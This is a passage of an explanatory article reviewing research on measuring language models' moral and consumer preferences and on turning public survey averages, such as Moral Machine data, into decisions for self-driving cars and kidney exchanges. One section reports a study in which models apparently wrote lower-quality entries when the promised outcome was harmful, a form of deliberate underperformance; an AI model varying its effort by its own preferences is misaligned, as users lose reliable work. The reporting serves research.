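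Random variation would also shift the answers somewhat, but a control experiment on Llama 3.3 suggests that it is not the main cause. The model compared countries on traits such as beauty or democracy. Changing the context made a significant difference in 37 percent of tests, compared with 10 percent for rephrasing the question and 5 percent for changing how randomly the model picks its words.

Trhlik and colleagues cannot tell whether the model's preferences shift or it is predicting what a Reddit user or a teacher would want to read. Either way, the version with no task, which earlier studies used, is not a neutral midpoint, because only the Reddit version differed more from the other contexts.

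### Whether the answers fit one scale

No value scale can represent a circular ranking, in which x is worse than y, y is worse than z, and z is worse than x. For the largest models in *Utility Engineering*, fewer than 1 percent of triples formed such a circle after averaging over both orders of the options.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026), Wasson, Song and colleagues reported a stricter test. They asked five models which of two short stories was morally worse. Each story described a violation of one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical safety. They did not average the results over the two orders in which the stories could be presented. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model before it wrote anything, so they did not need to sample its answer repeatedly.

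Each model was given 12 sets of 21 pairs, one set for each of six severity levels in each of two orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's leanings fitted a single ranking. In only 8 of those did the model also favor one option with a probability of at least 90 percent on every pair. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a single ranking and 6 meeting the stricter standard. DeepSeek V3.2 had 9 sets that fitted a single ranking, but none met the stricter standard.

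Whether 36 out of 60 is a poor result depends on the comparison. If coin flips had decided the leaning on each pair, all 21 leanings would fit one ranking in only about 1 of 400 sets, so the answers clearly have structure. The result also conflicts less with *Utility Engineering* than it seems to. Seven principles form 35 triples, so if each triple independently had even a 1 percent chance of forming a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), about 30 percent of sets would fit no single ranking.

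The effect of story order is more damaging. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping which story came first changed the ranking or the circles in it. In one, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second mildest in Grok 4.1 Fast's ranking. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models each fitted a single ranking, and these four rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm first and disloyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match any individual set.

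Human raters judged the stories about physical harm to be more severe than the others, so the average ranking may partly reflect severity. That doesn't affect the test for circles. All five models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning might make them more consistent.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested whether models' judgments were consistent in amount as well as order, but only for consumer choices. They gave six models a description of a customer's tastes and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. One asked for the most the customer would pay for an item. The other asked how much the price of one offer would have to change before the customer considered two offers equally good. If a traveller would pay at most $400 for one flight and $460 for another, and both cost the same,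 the price of the second should have to rise by $60 before the traveller considers them equally good.

No model passed on all nine combinations of product and customer. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on all nine, and Qwen 3.6 failed on four. The best-fitting values were still off by about 2 to 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments and by 19 to 45 percent for hotels. Answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers in 2 to 13 percent of comparisons, depending on the model.

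People are inconsistent about prices too, and Ford and colleagues had no human respondents for comparison. Their models were also estimating a customer's tastes, not trading off lives. But answers to the two kinds of question could be compared in dollars, and they still disagreed. Exchange rates between lives usually come from only one kind of question, so a similar disagreement could go unnoticed.

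### Problems shared with people and problems of their own

A forced choice hides indifference in models as it does in people. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It always took the money when the amount was $10,000 and always took the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the fixed "A" as a way of expressing indifference, and found that scales predicted other choices better when they counted such cases as 50–50. However, a slight bias toward the letter A would produce the same pattern, because it would change the answer only when the options were close in value.

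*Who Gets the Kidney?* found that models rarely express indecision even when they can, so adding an equality option or a coin flip may help less with models than it does with people. A model that never picks the coin flip may still lack a firm preference.

Models are easier to survey in other respects. Each question can start a fresh conversation, so nothing carries over from the last one. Researchers can also show every pair in both orders, which could tire human respondents.

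Language models can refuse to answer a scenario, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine had to click on a picture to continue. In Takemoto's study, PaLM 2 gave a usable answer to almost every scenario, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to about 95 percent, and the smaller Llama 2 to about 80 percent. A larger Llama 2 gave almost none, so Takemoto left it out. If a model refuses a fifth of the scenarios and has an AMCE of 0.50 in the rest, its AMCE over all scenarios could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.60, depending on how it would have answered the ones it refused.

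The models' training data may also include articles about the survey. Companies rarely disclose this data, and the Moral Machine's results are widely known. A program generates the scenarios, so the exact ones are new, but a model could have learned from articles that people tend to save the young. A short distance from the human averages might then reflect training on the published findings more than similar judgement.

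### From rankings to behaviour

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were policies and numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of the choices held back for testing.

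The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, a model wrote one version for an outcome near the top of its own ranking and another for an outcome near the bottom. Three other language models judged which version was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

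| Difference between the two prompts | Share of decided comparisons won by the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7 to 53.6 percent, so any effect of the ranking on quality was small. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. The harmful outcomes seem to have lowered quality, so the models did not simply ignore the promised consequence.

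The main comparison may have been too mild to show an effect, because in three of the four domains even the low-ranked outcome saved lives. Writing quality is also only one kind of behaviour. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A fitted exchange rate may therefore be better evidence of what a model will recommend than of how hard it will work, and a system that asks a model whom to help first relies on its recommendations.

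## Attempts to build survey averages into machine decisions

A machine can also apply survey averages directly, without a language model. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built such a system from an early batch of Moral Machine data. Three of them were on the team behind the Moral Machine website. They meant the system as a last resort, for dilemmas that a car has no technical way to avoid and that the law does not settle.

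### One set of weights from 1.3 million people

The data came from 1,303,778 visitors, who made 18,254,285 choices between two outcomes. The researchers described each outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty count how many of each type of character would die, such as pregnant women or cats, and one gives the total. The other two record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians and whether they are crossing legally.

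The system first fits a preference vector, a list of 23 weights, to each visitor. Multiplying each weight by the matching number and adding the results gives an outcome's score for that visitor, and

chance of choosing outcome x over outcome z = Φ(score of x − score of z)

This is the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues later fitted to language models, but with the same spread for every outcome. Each visitor's weights are fitted to make that visitor's own choices most probable. The system then averages the 1.3 million vectors, one weight at a time. It does this in advance because a car has no time to run 1.3 million models in an emergency. When a car faces a dilemma, it scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score.

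Noothigattu and colleagues treat this last step as a vote, and they prove a result that seems to make the choice of voting rule irrelevant. If all voters' scores vary randomly around the average scores, the option with the highest average score will win or tie under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support. But averaging has already removed any lasting disagreements among these hypothetical voters. When people disagree consistently, as real people do, an average of weights can pick a different winner than a vote would.

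Suppose two outcomes differ in only one feature, and three voters give it weights of 1, 1 and −3. A system that averages the weights gets −0.33 and picks the second outcome. In a vote, the first two voters would each choose the first outcome 84 percent of the time and the third almost never would, so the first outcome would win with 56 percent of the votes.

The third voter's weight outweighs the other two. Inconsistent answers shrink fitted weights, as they probably did in the one-second driving trials, so averaging gives people with rigid views more influence than people who waver.

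### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues measured how often averaging changes the winner in 3,000 test dilemmas. They drew visitors at random, used each visitor's fitted vector to simulate a ranking of the options, and combined the rankings with a Borda count. The average weights gave the same winner as the Borda count in 98.2 percent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 percent of those with ten. With two options, a Borda count is a majority vote, so conflicts like the one between the three voters seem to be rare.

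"Accuracy" here means agreement with simulated votes. The average and the simulated votes are both calculated from the same fitted vectors, so if those vectors misrepresent people, the average can match the simulated vote perfectly and still fail to match what people would choose. The researchers could not check the vectors themselves in a similar way, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would decide together about a new dilemma. Instead, they tested the fitting step on invented voters with ten weights each. The fitted vectors led to the right winner 84.3 percent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4 percent of the time with 100.

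Real visitors answered only about 14 comparisons each, but the model has 23 weights per person, so many different sets of weights will usually fit one person's answers perfectly. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few. They point to later work that improved predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, which lets the model use other people's answers to fill gaps in one person's. They also expect averaging to cancel much of the noise, but it would not remove errors that many visitors share.

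None of these figures measures moral correctness. If most visitors were prejudiced against homeless people, a system that reproduced the prejudice in every dilemma would score 100 percent.

### What happens to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine how averaging treats people who disagree with most others. They assume two groups, each of whose members share the same vector of preference weights. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes no decision, so only a vector's direction matters, and they give all vectors the same length. They also assume that dilemmas point in all directions equally often. Two groups whose vectors are at right angles then disagree on half of all dilemmas.

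Under these assumptions, the minority's share of the disputed cases is

(angle between the average and the majority) ÷ (angle between the minority and the majority)

Suppose the minority is 30 percent of the population and the vectors are at right angles. The average vector lies about 23 degrees from the majority's, so the minority gets its way in 23 ÷ 90, or 26 percent, of disputes. The formula gives these results for other cases:

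| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas they disagree on | Disputes won by a 10% minority | By a 30% minority | By a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 9.7% | 29.6% | 39.8% |
| 90° | 50% | 7.0% | 25.8% | 37.4% |
| 150° | 83% | 2.3% | 12.5% | 25.5% |

Under averaging, the minority always wins less than its share of the population. The result is almost proportional when the groups nearly agree, but the shortfall grows as they disagree more.

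The minority does worse if people misreport their preferences to influence the outcome. Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average matches its own true vector. In the example where a 30 percent minority's vector is at a right angle to the majority's, the majority would report a vector about 25 degrees beyond its true one, away from the minority, and the minority's share of disputes would fall from 26 percent to zero. The majority wins every dispute whenever there is an equilibrium, meaning that neither group could gain by changing only its own report. If the groups are close in size and almost directly opposed, no equilibrium exists, and each group always has a reason to change its report again. For a 40 percent minority, this happens when the vectors are about 138 degrees or more apart.

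Strategic answers seem unlikely on the Moral Machine, where visitors had no reason to think their answers would control any car. They would be more likely if manufacturers announced that the next survey would set the rules. Feffer and colleagues argue that, to answer strategically, people would need to know only the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups, and could do so without coordinating.

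When people answer honestly, averaging gives the minority more say than a separate vote on each dilemma, because the majority would win every vote. The accuracy test by Noothigattu and colleagues counts any departure from the simulated vote as an error, whereas Feffer and colleagues see such departures as what gives the minority a say. In the real data, the average agreed with the simulated vote 98.2 percent of the time, so people on the losing side rarely got their way. That is easier to accept if different people lose each time than if the same people always do.

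Feffer and colleagues consider two alternatives. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in their two-group model, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Following the preferences of one person chosen at random also removes the incentive, and gives a 30 percent minority a 30 percent chance of deciding, but few people would want a random stranger to decide how cars treat everyone.

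### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Some designers have used survey weights only to break ties. Kidney exchanges arrange swaps between patients whose willing donors are not a medical match, and several sets of swaps may allow the same maximum number of transplants. Noothigattu and colleagues describe how Freedman and colleagues used public preferences only to choose among such sets. Freedman and colleagues asked 289 workers on Mechanical Turk about eight simplified types of patient and fitted a weight to each type. The exchange then picks the set whose patients have the highest total weight. An error in the weights can change which patients receive kidneys, but it cannot reduce the number of transplants.

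Noothigattu and colleagues identify a flaw in adding up these weights. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 percent of the time, the young patient gets nine times the weight, but that doesn't make the young patient's transplant nine times as valuable to society.

Survey questions that compare one patient with another can't determine which scale to use when adding up patients' weights, and the choice can change who gets a kidney. Suppose three types of patient have weights of 9, 4 and 1, and a kidney exchange can treat either one patient of the first type and one of the third, or two of the second type. The totals are 10 and 8, so it chooses the first pair. The logarithms of the weights, about 2.2, 1.4 and 0, fit the same survey answers equally well on the logistic scale used for value-of-life coefficients. Their totals are 2.2 and 2.8, so the exchange would choose the second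 pair.

### Weights from 89 people at a Dutch university

In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (December 2025), Gros, Kester and colleagues describe accidents by their consequences instead of by types of victim. They recruited 89 people on a university campus, 78 percent of them students, and analysed the responses of 87. Each person judged 24 written scenarios that varied in six respects: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's stage of life, the legality of the car's action, and environmental damage.

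The resulting rule has two stages. If one action would cause death or serious injury and the other at most a minor injury, the car takes the less harmful action. Otherwise, it adds up weights for all six features, using one set for serious accidents and another for minor ones. The separate sets let priorities change with severity. For example, harming someone who bore no responsibility carried a penalty of 1.89 in serious accidents and 0.72 in minor ones.

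In tests on answers held back from the fitting, the model predicted 63.8 percent of choices between the two actions, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Disagreement between participants limits how well any such model can do. Participants' agreement was 0.29 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At that level, if both actions were about equally popular overall, even a model that always gave the majority's answer would match at most about 77 percent of choices. The fitted weights therefore got about halfway from guessing to the best a single shared rule could achieve.

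Some of the weights are also too uncertain to act on. In serious accidents, harming a young or middle-aged adult carried a larger penalty (1.77) than harming a child (1.30). The standard errors are 0.63 and 0.66, and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.82, so the gap of 0.47 has a standard error of about 0.39 and could easily be due to chance. A car that used these weights would still protect the adult over the child, all else equal.

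Gros and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. They next want to show people the decisions the model would make and the reasons for them, and to revise the weights if people object. This would test whether people accept the model's decisions, which predictive accuracy can't establish because people may reject a rule that describes their own choices well.

### Keeping moral views separate

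A single average hides whether people agree. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021), a proposal from Delft University of Technology, sorts people into a few classes with different moral weights. The machine would remain uncertain about which class is right, using each class's share of the population as its degree of belief in that class's view.

The researchers used answers from 99 Dutch car commuters, who each accepted or rejected 16 transport policies. The policies changed car tax, travel time, serious injuries and deaths. A statistical model found classes of commuters and their weights together, without anyone assigning commuters to classes in advance. One class, 14 percent of the sample, cared only about lower taxes. A second class, 65 percent, wanted improvements in everything, especially fewer injuries, and the remaining 22 percent cared most about travel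 time. The standard criterion for choosing the number of classes favoured four or more, but the researchers stopped at three to keep the classes interpretable.

Despite the title, the demonstration never outputs "I don't know". For each policy, it multiplies each class's score by the size of the class, adds the results, and picks the policy with the highest total. Since the scores are themselves weighted sums, this is the same as scoring each policy with the average of the three preference vectors, weighted by class size. The classes affect how the model estimates the preference weights, but the decision uses only the average.

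This may explain why the method changed so little. Martinho and colleagues compared it with a model that gives everyone the same weights, using 5,000 random pairs of policies. The models disagreed on 85 pairs (1.7 percent), all of them close calls.

A machine could instead use the classes to report how people disagree. One of the 16 policies lowers taxes and travel time but increases injuries and deaths, and another does the reverse. The tax class and the travel-time class both score the first policy higher, while the largest class strongly favours the second. The demonstration picks the second. It could instead report that about 65 percent of people favour the safer policy and about 35 percent the cheaper and faster one, and refer the decision to an official. That would work for transport policy, where there is time to debate, but not for a car with failed brakes, which has to act immediately.

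### When the spread changes the decision

Uncertainty about an average matters only if it could change what the machine does. Suppose a car has two options left. One exposes a child to a 30 percent risk of death, and the other exposes an adult to a 45 percent risk. If a child counts for v adults, the expected losses are 0.30 × v and 0.45. Protecting the child is better only if

v > 0.45 ÷ 0.30 = 1.5

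If defensible estimates of v run from 1.2 to 2.9, some tell the car to protect the child and others the adult, so the survey does not settle the case. If they run from 1.6 to 2.9, they all give the same answer, and nobody needs to know which is best. The same range of estimates can also be too wide for one accident and precise enough for another:

| Risk to the child | Risk to the adult | Protect the child if v exceeds | Verdict of estimates from 1.2 to 2.9 |
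|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 1.1 | All protect the child |
| 30% | 45% | 1.5 | Divided |
| 10% | 40% | 4.0 | All protect the adult |

A standard error alone is a poor guide to the range. Of the four ways of combining Ana's and Ben's answers, only the arithmetic mean of adults per child gave a value above 1.5, so the choice of method alone could decide whom the car protects. The car's estimates add uncertainty too. If the risk to the child could be anywhere from 25 to 35 percent, the threshold could range from 1.8 down to about 1.3.

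Results from the Moral Machine cannot be used directly as v, because the deaths in its scenarios were certain and a share of forced choices is not a ratio of values, as the kidney weights showed. Researchers would have to ask people to trade off risks, and check whether people treat a 30 percent risk of death as 30 percent as bad as certain death.

*What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) explains how the same arithmetic already arises when cars interpret camera images. In its example, a vision system gives a 60 percent chance that part of an image shows the street and a 40 percent chance that it shows a dog. If missing a dog is twice as bad as falsely detecting one, the expected loss is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the label "street" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "dog", so the system should act as if there is a dog. The threshold is again 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, meaning that "dog" is the better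 label whenever missing a dog is more than 1.5 times as bad as falsely detecting one.

Chan and colleagues asked the public how seriously a system that detects pedestrians should treat different mix-ups, and collected 5,045 proposals. Answers differed significantly between people who took a passenger's perspective and those who took the perspective of someone outside the car, and also between men and women. These differences were large enough to affect how reliably the system detected pedestrians at a critical distance. Chan and colleagues neither recommend nor advise against using the proposals in real cars, which also have other sensors.

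### Whether the averages should decide

Even if every estimate of v exceeds 1.5, the car should protect the child only if the averages ought to decide. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object that a description of what people prefer cannot by itself establish what a machine ought to do. They compare inferring the second from the first to reasoning that dishonesty must be ethical because few people are honest. Philosophers call this mistake the naturalistic fallacy.

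Kim and colleagues find it plainly unacceptable to fill the gap with the premise that machines ought to reflect people's observed preferences, because whole societies have practised and condoned slavery and racism. They point out that the Moral Machine's designers avoided measuring racial bias by leaving race out of the scenarios. That was an ethical choice the designers did not take from the data. They would therefore need a reason to accept the public's preferences about sex or social status without the same scrutiny.

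Supporters of public input can argue from a more modest premise. Noothigattu and colleagues note that ethicists have disagreed for centuries, so engineers have no agreed principles to program. They consider an approximation that society accepts a reasonable substitute until better principles are available, and they would let legal and ethical principles override the vote wherever such principles exist. The case for elections is similar, because election results can have authority without being morally correct. This argument avoids the fallacy, but it requires a fair procedure, and polling self-selected website visitors who didn't know they were voting is a weak one.

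A second argument for public input is that if nobody asks the public, an engineer still decides how bad each mistake is, perhaps without noticing. Standard vision software picks the most probable label, which is the right rule only if all mistakes are equally bad. Chan and colleagues note that this rule treats running over a pedestrian as no worse than braking for an empty street. This argument is a good reason to make these judgments explicit and open to debate, but it doesn't show that a survey average is the right value to use.

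Supporters also hope that averaging will cancel individual moral mistakes, but a prejudice that most people share would survive it.

The German ethics commission's proposed ban on distinctions by personal features would remove some of these questions from public choice, since a child would have to count as much as an adult. Gros and colleagues also say that German law prohibits priority by age, although their participants' choices depended on age. In the threshold example, a car allowed to minimise risk but not to consider age would expose the child to the 30 percent risk rather than the adult to the 45 percent risk, even if every survey estimate exceeded 1.5.

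People who think a child has a special claim to protection will see this as a serious drawback. The main argument for accepting it is that equal protection should not depend on popularity. People who rank low in an average, such as the homeless or the very old, often have the least influence over it, and the analysis by Feffer and colleagues suggests that averaging would give them little protection.

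The voting system could comply with the ban, since its designers already put legal constraints first. They would have to replace the separate counts of 18 kinds of people with a single count and refit the remaining weights. The system would still consider the number of lives saved, whether those lives are human or pets, the crossing signal and the victims' position.

Bigman and Gray's results on sex, fitness and status suggest that the public might support much of the ban. Officials could therefore ask people which features a car may consider at all. That would be closer to a vote on a law than to a series of choices about who dies.

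The case for public input is also stronger when participants know the problem and have a stake in it. Some of the voting system's designers helped apply it at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees voted on which organisation should receive a donation. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models fitted to their answers predicted about 90 percent of their choices. These voters could also see the results and complain about them, whereas pedestrians hit by a car might not be able to.

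### What fitted weights miss

Even a fair vote would be a poor guide if the weights misrepresented how people think. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney and asked them to explain their choices for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Three of the researchers had also worked on the kidney-exchange weights.

Standard models assume that each additional unit of a feature counts the same. Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that violate this assumption. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Suppose having at least one dependent is worth 2 points to such a person, and further dependents add nothing. A straight line fitted to patients with zero, one and two dependents gives 1 point for each dependent. This undervalues the first dependent by half and wrongly implies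 that the person favors a patient with two dependents over a patient with one.

For some participants, the importance of one feature also depended on others. Some counted dependents only if they were young, and some gave more weight to time on the waiting list when the patients were otherwise similar. A model with one fixed weight per feature will average over such cases and may be wrong about each. Designers could add thresholds and combinations of features to the model, but each addition requires more answers from each person, and the Moral Machine collected too few per person even for the model with fixed weights.

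A more flexible model would not remove other difficulties. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, often while explaining them. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some wanted more information about the patients. People could also give the same answer for different reasons. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. A model might give drinking the same weight for both groups, but evidence that a patient had recovered from addiction should matter much more to the first group.

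Twenty interviews cannot show how common these patterns are, and people's explanations may not describe how they really decided. Simple weights can also predict choices well without copying the reasoning behind them, as the food charity's models did. Keswani and colleagues reply that people will have less reason to trust a machine's moral decisions if its reasoning doesn't resemble their own.

Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with substantial human oversight. A few hoped a machine would be more impartial than they were. They worried, for instance, that being parents made them favour patients with children. A preference vector fitted to their choices would include the bias they wanted the machine to correct.
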